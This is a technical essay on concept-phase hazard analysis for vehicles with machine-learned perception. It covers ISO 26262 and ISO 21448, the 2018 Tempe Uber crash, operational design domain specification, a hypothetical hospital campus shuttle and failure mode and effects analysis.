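# Hazard analysis at the concept phase for systems with learning components that can cause accidents without any internal failure

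## Accidents in which no component fails, and what the concept phase is for

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that examines how a machine could hurt people and what its design must do to prevent that. Traditionally, most of this work concerns faults such as a stuck valve, a loose wire or a software bug. But a machine that interprets its surroundings with a component trained on data can also cause an accident when every part is in working order. For example, a driverless vehicle's perception software might label a person as part of the background, and the vehicle would then drive on as it was designed to do on an empty road.

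The best time to look for such hazards is usually the concept phase, when engineers define a system's function and operating conditions, identify its hazards and set its top-level safety requirements. Detailed design comes later, so engineers can still change a vehicle's top speed or the streets it may use. Two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for road vehicles apply directly to this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.

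### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported investigators' early finding that the self-driving system had been operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) likewise found in its final report that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Investigators also examined the brakes, lights, suspension and electrics and found no defect that could have affected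 the car's performance.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. The trouble lay in what the software did next. It assigned each detected object to a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and began again. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

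| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
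| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the record of her steady movement from left to right. When a label held for a moment, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually do. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the system first registered an emergency, 4.4 seconds after it had first detected her.

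It was too late to avoid the collision within the braking limits that Uber had set. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, longer than the time left. The system then held back all emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and needless manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, the design called for an audible warning and a gradual slowdown, because hard braking could no longer prevent the collision and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

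The software never classed her as a pedestrian, it discarded the history of any object whose class changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB attributes the wrong path predictions to these three factors together. The technical factors it identifies also include the braking rules and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, which Uber did to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

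The official probable cause, however, was human inattention. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that mostly works. It traces all of these to a poor safety culture. It also names the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing. Uber had relied on a person to compensate for the software's limits, and that arrangement also failed, so the Tempe crash was not purely a perception accident.

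People at Uber knew about jaywalkers before the crash, but nobody had used that knowledge in designing the path predictor. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock, and their training covered that situation. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. A replay of one known accident is weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, but it suggests that ordinary engineering could have closed the gap if someone had looked for it.

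### From triggering condition to harm

Safety engineers have long distinguished faults from failures. A fault is a defect in a part, such as a cracked solder joint or a coding error, and a failure is the loss of the part's specified behaviour that can result. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guideline to ISO 26262, places an "error" between the two and notes that a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A failure of the larger system is a hazard only if it could contribute to an accident under certain conditions in its surroundings.

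A hazard is a potential source of harm, and here it always comes from the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a pedestrian detector on a laboratory bench can make repeated errors without endangering anybody.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines two further terms for accidents without a fault. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification, or a limit of technical performance, that can lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor may have limited range. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance in a scenario that activates the insufficiency. Both terms imply cause and effect, so the standard allows analysts to call an insufficiency "potential" until somebody has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A large share of the entries in a concept-phase analysis will have that status, because little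 or nothing has been built.

An example in the standard shows how the terms relate. A car with automated emergency braking is travelling on a highway when the system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the misidentification. ISO does not specify this circumstance, but it could be a bend that places the sign straight in front of the car. The functional insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, or an algorithm that misclassifies. When the triggering condition activates this insufficiency, the perception element produces a wrong result, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, causes hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, in this case unnecessary hard braking. The hazard is the potential for harm in that behaviour.

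For harm to occur, the scenario must also contain somebody whom the braking can hurt, and the people involved must fail to bring the situation under control. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, name the obvious outcome of braking with no obstacle ahead, a tail-end collision. If the road behind is empty, the false braking injures nobody, but the hazard still exists. In the ISO 21448 model, the traffic behind and the lack of control contribute to the harm, but its source is the behaviour of the braking car.

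Misuse can enter this chain at two places. A driver may create the triggering condition by switching on a highway function in a town, which is direct misuse. A driver who falls asleep while a system needs supervision can no longer correct it, but does not cause it to misread anything. ISO calls this indirect misuse.

The Tempe crash fits the scheme fairly well. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The unstable classification was a limit of performance. The missing goal for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification, and so, arguably, was the rule that discarded tracking history. These insufficiencies seem to have been dangerous only in combination, because the software might have predicted a midblock crossing from the person's measured speed if it had steadily classed them as a pedestrian. The standard calls an insufficiency that becomes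 dangerous only in conjunction with those of other elements a multiple-point functional insufficiency. The operator's distraction was indirect misuse. This mapping is made in hindsight. ISO 21448 appeared after the crash, first in a preliminary version in 2019, and it applies to series-production vehicles, so the mapping illustrates the terms and does not show that Uber broke a rule.

### Why a learning component errs without a fault

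A learning component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) contrasts it with a programmed component and lists the properties that matter for safety. The most important is that a trained model "typically does not operate perfectly and exhibits some error rate".

A hypothetical driverless campus shuttle travels at up to 25 km/h, and its camera feeds a trained pedestrian detector. In tests, the detector finds 995 of every 1,000 pedestrians. Nothing breaks when it misses one of the other five. The network gives the same wrong output each time it processes the same pixels, and a technician who opened the unit would find nothing to replace.

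The errors come from the way in which such a component is made. Developers train it on a subset of the inputs that it could meet in operation. That subset is necessarily incomplete, and nobody can guarantee that it is even representative. The model may also pick up details that happen to be common in the training pictures and have nothing to do with pedestrians. And the cases that matter most for safety tend to be rare, so even a representative collection may contain few of them. In effect the training set stands in for a specification. Salay and colleagues describe the trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to that set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, which leaves open how it will treat everything outside the set. (How far anyone can specify a task like "recognise a pedestrian" at all is a separate difficulty.)

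Measuring a learned component's error rate and designing around it, as one would with a bearing that wears out, is less reliable than it looks. The test result is an estimate with only a statistical guarantee, and a particular vehicle may experience a different rate because it meets only a finite number of situations, not the whole population of them. For the invented shuttle, 995 in 1,000 could be an average over sunny lunchtimes and rainy evenings, so the shuttle could do worse than that on a campus with many rainy evenings. Salay and colleagues also note that retraining can produce a different model even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

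Molloy and McDermid identify three sources of uncertainty in a trained model: the model may fit its task imperfectly, the input may be poor (in low light, for example), or someone may use the model outside the situations its developers intended it for. They add that such models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training, so a 93% confidence score for a detection gives weak protection on those inputs, which are the ones where protection matters.

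The consequences then spread to parts of the system that contain no learning. The decision-making software acts on a "world model", the machine's internal description of its surroundings, and Molloy and McDermid point out that the software has no other source to check it against. If a pedestrian is missing from the world model, even a flawless braking algorithm will not brake for them. The vehicle can therefore run into someone even though every stage after the camera does exactly what its design prescribes.

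### The concept phase under ISO 26262

Most vehicle engineers start from the well-established procedure for the concept phase in ISO 26262. It begins with the item definition, which describes the system under analysis and its function at the vehicle level. The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The analysts consider how the item could malfunction and combine each resulting hazard with the driving situations in which it would matter. Each combination is a hazardous event. The guideline gives the example of a vehicle that makes sudden jerky movements as it starts to cross an intersection. The analysts rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. The result is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough.

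Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the ASIL. The functional safety concept then states what functionality will achieve the goals, and later in development a technical safety concept states how hardware and software will implement it. The ISO guideline uses an airbag as an example. The hazard is unintended deployment, and the safety goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. The functional safety concept can include a redundant function to detect whether the vehicle is in a collision. The technical safety concept can specify two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the charge ignites.

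The procedure works well for the airbag because engineers know what accelerometer readings a collision produces. If the two sensors and two circuits meet their specifications, the airbag will behave safely, and the remaining worry is that one of them might not meet its specification.

The invented shuttle is a harder case. Its HARA would soon identify the hazard "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" and lead to a sensible safety goal. A team looking for malfunctions would then ask how the braking could fail. The camera could lose power, a cable could break, or a memory error could corrupt an image. The safety concept would therefore include a signal monitor that stops the shuttle when the picture disappears, and perhaps a second processor to check the first. Even if all these measures worked perfectly, the shuttle could still fail to brake because its detector did not recognise a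 person bent under a large umbrella.

### The assumption that the intended function is safe

The gap in ISO 26262 is deliberate. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2018) confines the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. The first edition (ISO, 2011) had the same limit and stated that the standard does not address the nominal performance of systems such as adaptive cruise control, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them. ISO 21448 spells out the assumption behind this limit: the older standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a vehicle deviate from it.

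ISO 21448 drops the assumption that a hazard must come from a malfunction. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from functional insufficiencies. Under the ISO 26262 definition, something that could harm people counts as a hazard only if it stems from a malfunction of the system under analysis. ISO 21448 adapts this definition to refer to hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, so analysts can record a hazard without first finding a broken part. They also analyse the specification itself, because it may describe behaviour that is dangerous in some circumstances. The remedy may be to change the function or to restrict where the vehicle uses it.

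Among the causes of hazardous events, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers controls and displays that confuse the user, and functional insufficiencies, including those of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. Both standards cover foreseeable misuse and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, such as weather or other road users. A separate cybersecurity standard covers attacks on the vehicle's software, and standards for specific technologies cover their direct physical dangers, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. ISO 21448 also excludes established systems with well-trusted verification methods, such as airbags. Its current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was published in 2022, and ISO has marked it for revision.

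Definitions of hazard outside the car industry are less often tied to malfunction. ISO 26262 restricts its definition to its own scope and, in a note quoted by Salay and colleagues, gives "potential source of harm" as a more general one. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, and ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, both use this general definition, which doesn't require a failure. Manufacturers following ISO 14971 are expected to identify hazards in normal conditions as well as in fault conditions. Under ISO 12100, an exposed moving blade is a hazard even when the machine is working perfectly. Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 for a broader definition in ISO 26262 too, partly because drivers who come to trust an assistance system may lose skill and attention, which can lead to harm without any malfunction or any misuse in the usual sense. In a related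 case a year later, the Tempe operator took long glances at a phone.

### Is an insufficiency a fault under another name?

Some people do not accept that accidents like the one in Tempe need their own category. Engineers already distinguish random faults, such as a transistor that burns out, from systematic faults, which are built into every copy of a product. On this view, a pedestrian detector that cannot detect people carrying umbrellas has a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 already contains many requirements for such faults. ISO acknowledges in ISO 21448 that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults.

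The objection has support in the older standard, whose guideline attributes systematic faults to "design or specification issues". That sounds much like an insufficiency of specification. The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 defines failure as the end of an intended behaviour as the result of a fault. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis tool, defines it more broadly as a loss of the ability to perform a function "as required". According to a note there, this is a stricter condition than performing the function as specified, so an incorrect specification can lead to a failure. The Uber car failed under this definition, since any reasonable requirement would include not hitting people. Salay and colleagues likewise count a trained model's wrong output as a failure and assume that such a model will fail from time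 to time.

ISO addresses the question of classification on practical grounds and leaves it largely unresolved. The measures against functional insufficiencies are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those in ISO 26262, which covers deviations from a function presumed to be safe.

The objection seems right about Uber's rule for discarding tracking history, a design decision that a reviewer could have found and corrected and that many engineers would call a design fault. It seems weak about the invented shuttle's detector, which misses five pedestrians in 1,000 even though no single line of code is wrong. Better training may lower that number, but Salay and colleagues consider it unlikely that more or better training data alone can make the error rate acceptable where the ASIL is high. Calling these misses a fault seems to add little, since no repair would eliminate them.

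A team that classifies misreadings as systematic faults will tend to use the usual remedies, some of which do not help. For example, a second copy of the same detector, given the same image, makes the same mistake. A second detector with a different model and different training data might help, and Salay and colleagues recommend one because disagreement between the two can reveal a possible error. A team would think of this only after asking what the detector gets wrong when nothing in it has failed.

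A company can combine the two analyses. ISO notes that engineers can draw on both standards when they derive requirements, and a single list of vehicle-level hazards can serve for both if it has room for both kinds of cause. For the shuttle, the entry "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" would list a failed camera in one column and a person under an umbrella in the other.

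## Describing the intended function and its operating conditions

A hazard analysis compares what a system might do with what it should do, so analysts need a written description of the intended function before they start. In ISO 26262, this description is the item definition. It can cover the outside world briefly for an airbag, but much of it concerns the outside world when a machine has to interpret its surroundings, including the people nearby and how the machine might misread what is around it.

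The description starts with the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as "stops for anyone in its path". ISO 21448 offers the "use case" as a format, which can include one or more scenarios, the functional range (for example, the maximum speed and deceleration), the desired behaviour, the system boundaries, and assumptions about the environment and the people operating the system. Its definition of intended behaviour allows for the inherent limits of the technology, and it warns that this behaviour might not match what a driver expects. For example, an emergency brake designed to respond only to moving objects behaves as intended when it does not brake for a parked car. The known limits of the sensors and the training data therefore belong in the description from the beginning.

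The analysts also need a first sketch of the architecture. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides an autonomous system's work into sensing its environment, understanding it by building a world model, deciding what to do, and acting. At the concept phase, the sketch should show only which part does which job, what information passes between the parts, and where the system ends. The system may extend beyond the vehicle. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses driverless delivery vehicles in a depot where the infrastructure does some of the sensing and computing, so a description of the vehicle alone would have left out part of its perception.

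McDermid and colleagues start their safety process with the operating context because the same machine can be dangerous in different ways in different places. Their example is a humanoid robot that works in a retirement home or in a factory. Engineers define the system's autonomous capabilities, operating domain and operating scenarios, then argue that the domain description includes everything that could affect safe operation. Nobody can prove this completeness on paper, so a practical substitute is to have people who know the place, such as porters and security staff, look for omissions.

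The description must also cover the other people and machines present, what the designers assume about them, and foreseeable misuse of the system. ISO's examples of misuse include a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the vehicle drives itself, which can make an injury worse. Even in a driverless service, a dispatcher in a control room could switch the system on outside its specified conditions.

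### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

Under ISO 26262, engineers develop the safety goals into a chain of increasingly detailed requirements, down to the software, and check each level against the one above. After the standard's first edition came out, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that this chain breaks when a system has to recognise objects.

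The argument starts from the models of the world that engineers use to get from a goal to a requirement. An airbag designer, for example, equates "accident" with a certain acceleration. This is an oversimplification. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a pothole produced the same acceleration and set off an airbag. But the model at least covers every possible input, and engineers can work out in advance where it is likely to go wrong.

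Nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes, so engineers building an object recognition system collect labelled samples, choose a general-purpose function and tune its parameters until it fits the samples. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result "underspecified", because even thousands of hours of recorded driving do not determine the right answer for most situations. They illustrate how a good fit can mislead with points from a short stretch of a sine curve, which a straight line fits well although no straight line could follow the whole curve.

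This leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements. Tests can show that programmers implemented the learning algorithm correctly and that its output agrees with the samples, but neither result shows that the vehicle meets the goal. For example, engineers could test every untrained neuron in a neural network and learn only that each neuron was implemented correctly.

Salay and colleagues took up the argument in 2017, using pedestrians as their example. A vehicle operates among people, so it has to recognise human categories, and there is evidence that people need examples as well as rules to define such categories. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, consider a candidate rule that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. Nearly everything that fits the rule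 is a pedestrian, but the rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on concepts such as "leg" and "arm", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

A dictionary does not help much either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot" and suggests writing "person" in the specification instead, as closer to the real intent. On a hospital campus, using "pedestrian" in the dictionary sense would leave wheelchair users out of the specification.

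Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262's software checking depends on a specification. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of both the verification and the testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can interpret the software's inner workings. If there is a specification but engineers can't interpret the software, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

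### Partial specifications and data requirements

Salay and colleagues still see a use for specification. A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can trace it to a hazard. Below that level, Salay and Czarnecki propose two documents: the strongest possible partial specification of behaviour, and a specification of the training and testing data. A partial specification is valuable because it constrains a potentially infinite set of inputs, which a list of samples cannot do.

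Some partial specifications are necessary conditions. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so a pedestrian detection of something taller is almost certainly false. Checking this condition helps prevent needless braking, but it does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian, which is usually the more serious error. Catching misses requires a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, and the grounding problem is worst for sufficient conditions.

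Invariants look more useful against misses. An invariant is a requirement that a certain change to the input not affect the output. If F is the detector, I an image and g the change, the invariant is F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image. Engineers can take a picture in which the detector finds a person, darken it or add snow, and require the same answer, without defining "person". Deciding how much change to allow is difficult, since no camera could detect anybody in complete darkness. According to *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), developers often fail to specify what counts as a small change in the input. The operating conditions can set the limit. If the vehicle operates only above a certain light level, the invariant needs to hold only down to that level.

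Salay and Czarnecki also suggest constraints from context, such as a maximum distance between a pedestrian and the road. These need care, because a partial specification can be wrong and then becomes an insufficiency itself. The missing goal for jaywalkers in Uber's software was in effect such a constraint.

Salay and Czarnecki want the data to cover the possible inputs well, with more samples where an error would be more dangerous. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a worked example for a pedestrian emergency braking system. Its data requirements concern relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. They refer to the system's operating conditions, so the training set leaves out heavy snowfall. One requirement is that no image contains more than one pedestrian. This would matter to an analyst who wanted to reuse the detector at a hospital, where people often walk in groups, because the detector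 was trained without images of groups.

Companies seem to find it hard to describe the intended function and its operating conditions. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), practitioners described high-level performance metrics where one might expect detailed requirements for the whole perception system. One interviewee warned that slightly wrong requirements on sensors, data or annotation can cause "complete degradation of the entire system".

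The reply therefore resolves only part of the objection. Partial specifications and data requirements give a concept-phase team definite things to write down and check, which is much better than a bare collection of images. But data requirements still describe samples, sorted by the characteristics somebody thought of. If nobody thinks of hospital beds, the data can meet every coverage target without containing one. Spanfelner and colleagues accept that some gap will always remain and look for evidence that the risk from it is small enough. It seems sensible for the item definition to list what the team could not specify, because the later analyses will need it.

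### Writing down the operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers specify that the system will function. It includes the weather, the roads and the time of day, and ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) also includes conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. The standard distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real place and everything that happens there, and the current operational domain, which is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. For example, a campus shuttle's ODD may exclude snow even though the campus gets snow in January. Since no practical ODD covers everything in the target operational domain, the standard calls for an objective boundary between the two and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

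ISO 34503 arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy under three headings. Scenery consists of fixed elements such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Much of this comes from *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as PAS 1883. BSI withdrew this specification in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. Outside road traffic, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a similar "operational envelope" for ships, with its own taxonomy.

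An analyst can use an ODD only if its limits are measurable. A team can test a limit such as "rain up to 2.5 mm per hour" and check it with a rain gauge, which is not possible with "good weather". Limits may also depend on each other. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph when dry but only 40 mph in rain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) analyses hazards and their causes to find the conditions that matter, then derives numerical rules that combine vehicle lighting, fog, sun angle and speed. Separate limits on each factor would miss such combinations.

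Khastgir requires the system to monitor the conditions as it drives, although a safety operator or dispatcher may do this during trials. Neither Khastgir nor ISO 34503 covers the detailed requirements for monitoring, so the team should write down, next to each condition, what will measure it. Excluding fog from the ODD gives little protection if neither the vehicle nor its dispatcher can detect it.

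A machine-readable format can catch some omissions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a template based on ISO 34503 and written in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. In their example, the template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so an ODD that omits this is invalid. Such checks cover only the conditions already in the template.

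*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains two conventions from OpenODD, an industry format, for conditions that an ODD does not specify. Restrictive mode puts them outside the ODD, and permissive mode puts them inside. If a permissive ODD does not mention steam from a laundry vent, the designers have promised that the vehicle can handle steam, possibly without anyone having considered it. If the document does not state its mode, the test team may leave steam out while the operator assumes that the vehicle can drive through it. Broad terms cause similar trouble because, under Khastgir's rules, someone who specifies a general category must comply with all its subcategories, even unmentioned ones. An unqualified "rain" therefore includes a cloudburst. Restrictive mode seems safer for a learning component because it leaves forgotten conditions outside the ODD.

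Even a precise ODD does not state what the vehicle must do. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) propose specifying "competencies", each combining a behaviour, its conditions and the criteria for judging it. One of their examples is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. They consider low-speed "hub" sites, such as freight yards, especially underspecified, partly because vehicles there follow the site's own rules as well as traffic law. A hospital campus probably has the same problem and many more pedestrians.

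### End-to-end designs

The sense, understand, decide and act sketch describes a system with separate parts, but an end-to-end design uses a single model trained to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Salay and colleagues discuss a network that produces steering commands from raw sensor data, without the usual steps of detecting lanes and planning a path.

An end-to-end design removes the internal interfaces. In a conventional system, the detector passes the planner a list of objects, and an analyst can ask what happens if a person is missing from the list, appears late or is in the wrong position. McDermid and colleagues rely on this boundary when they analyse errors in the world model separately from decisions that would be bad even with a perfect world model. An end-to-end system may have no such list. The analyst can still study the input images and output commands, but can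 no longer tell whether the system failed to brake because it missed the person or because it made a bad decision.

A team could look inside the trained model for regions that act as a detector or a planner. Salay and colleagues object that such structure emerges from training, so retraining can change it arbitrarily. They add that end-to-end training can need exponentially more data in some cases, and recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs. Their objection concerns the analysis and does not show that end-to-end vehicles drive worse. A team that chooses an end-to-end design can still describe its behaviour, its ODD and its data, but has to do most of its hazard analysis at the vehicle level.

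### The campus shuttle

The hypothetical campus shuttle has a conventional architecture. Its description covers only how it behaves towards people, not how it detects other vehicles. "Pedestrian" here means any person outside a vehicle, on foot or not.

| Part of the description | Invented campus shuttle |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Carries patients, visitors and staff around a fixed loop on a hospital campus, with no driver |
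| Behaviour | Brakes for any pedestrian in its path and waits until the path is clear |
| Functional range | At most 25 km/h; brakes give 3 m/s²; 0.5 s delay between image and braking |
| Scenery | Paved campus roads and space shared with pedestrians |
| Environment | Daylight and dusk, down to 50 lux; dry weather or light rain, up to 2.5 mm per hour |
| People and machines nearby | Walkers, wheelchair users, people on crutches, cyclists, porters with beds, cars, ambulances |
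| Conditions not listed | Outside the ODD (restrictive mode) |
| Monitoring | A dispatcher watches light and rain readings and stops the service when they leave the permitted range |
| Foreseeable misuse | Passengers stand up during the ride; pedestrians step out to make the shuttle stop; the dispatcher keeps it running in heavy rain to clear a queue |
| Architecture | Camera (sense), trained pedestrian detector (understand), planner (decide), brakes (act); the detector sends the planner a list of pedestrians and their positions |
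| Known limits | Low sun and drops on the lens degrade the image; the training pictures come mostly from city streets in daylight, with few wheelchairs and no hospital beds |

These figures determine how early the detector must detect a person. At 25 km/h, or 6.9 m/s, the shuttle covers 3.5 m during the delay and another 8.0 m while braking, so it needs about 11.5 m to stop. Stopping takes 2.8 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 4 m. "In its path" must therefore include people about to enter the path, but the description of the behaviour in the table does not yet specify this.

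The description also rests on assumptions that later analysis can overturn. Five of them are:

1. Every pedestrian comes into the camera's view early enough for the shuttle to stop. Someone who steps out from behind a parked ambulance may be much closer than 11.5 m.
2. The detector recognises people at the hospital about as well as those in its test pictures. Its result of 995 in 1,000 may say little about a patient lying on a bed.
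3. The 0.5 s delay covers everything between the image and the start of braking. If the planner waits for several matching detections before it reacts, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.7 m.
4. The brakes give 3 m/s² everywhere on the loop. If the engineers measured this on level ground, a 5% downhill slope would lengthen the stopping distance to about 13 m, and wet leaves could lengthen it further.
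5. The dispatcher notices in time when conditions leave the ODD, and the shuttle can then stop safely wherever it is. The readings may come from the other side of the campus, and a stationary shuttle could block the ambulance entrance.

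## Failure mode and effects analysis: what it finds and what it misses

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is often the first method engineers apply to a new design. They list the parts, ask how each one could fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system. The US military published the first description of the method in 1949. With it, engineers moved from finding failures in tests to predicting them while they could still change the design. Car makers in Europe and North America now expect FMEAs from their suppliers, and ISO 26262 requires this kind of analysis.

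### The procedure

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the quality centre of the German car industry association, divides the work into seven steps:

1. Plan the analysis and set its boundaries.
2. Break the system down into parts.
3. State the function of each part and the requirements on it.
4. For each function, write down how it could fail (the failure mode), what would cause this, and what effect it would have on the levels above.
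5. Rate the risk of each entry.
6. Choose actions to reduce the risks, name the people responsible, set deadlines, and check that the actions worked.
7. Document the results and communicate them.

MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) gives a typical entry from step 4. The part is the main motor of a hoist, and the failure mode is that it does not move. The possible causes are defective bearings, a loss of power and broken springs. The motor cannot raise the hoist, so the brake holds the hoist and its load in place.

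In step 5, the team gives each entry three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how likely the cause is to arise. Detection is how likely the planned checks are to find the problem in time, where 10 means least likely. Traditionally, teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and worked on the entries with the highest RPNs first.

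Multiplying the ratings can hide important differences. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure with ratings of 10, 8 and 3 to one with ratings of 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. Older practice therefore had a separate rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its RPN.

Current automotive practice uses "action priority" in place of the RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, introduced it in a joint handbook in 2019. The team looks up each combination of ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. AIAG (2019) also announced a supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response, which covers whether the vehicle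 detects a failure during operation and responds to it. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a widely used FMEA standard, has since adopted both. The RPN is still used, including in recent work on machine learning.

### Rating the shuttle's detector

The invented campus shuttle needs only a few rows to show where the trouble starts. The ratings are invented too.

| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
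|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sends no image | Broken cable | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Detector misses a pedestrian | No defect to name | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Detector misses a pedestrian in low sun | No defect to name | 10 | 6 | 8 | 480 |

Severity is 10 throughout because the shuttle could hit someone. For the detector, occurrence starts at 3 because it did well in its tests, and detection is 8 because those tests are unlikely to show which people it will miss.

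The RPN doubles from the second row to the third. Both rows have the same camera, detector and software, and differ only in the position of the sun.

AIAG and VDA (2019) define occurrence as a prediction of how often the failure cause will occur, and one of their scales expresses it in incidents per thousand items or vehicles. This scale makes sense for a bearing, since a few in every thousand will be defective, but much less sense for the detector, because a thousand shuttles would all carry identical copies of it. The shuttles would differ in how often they encounter low sun.

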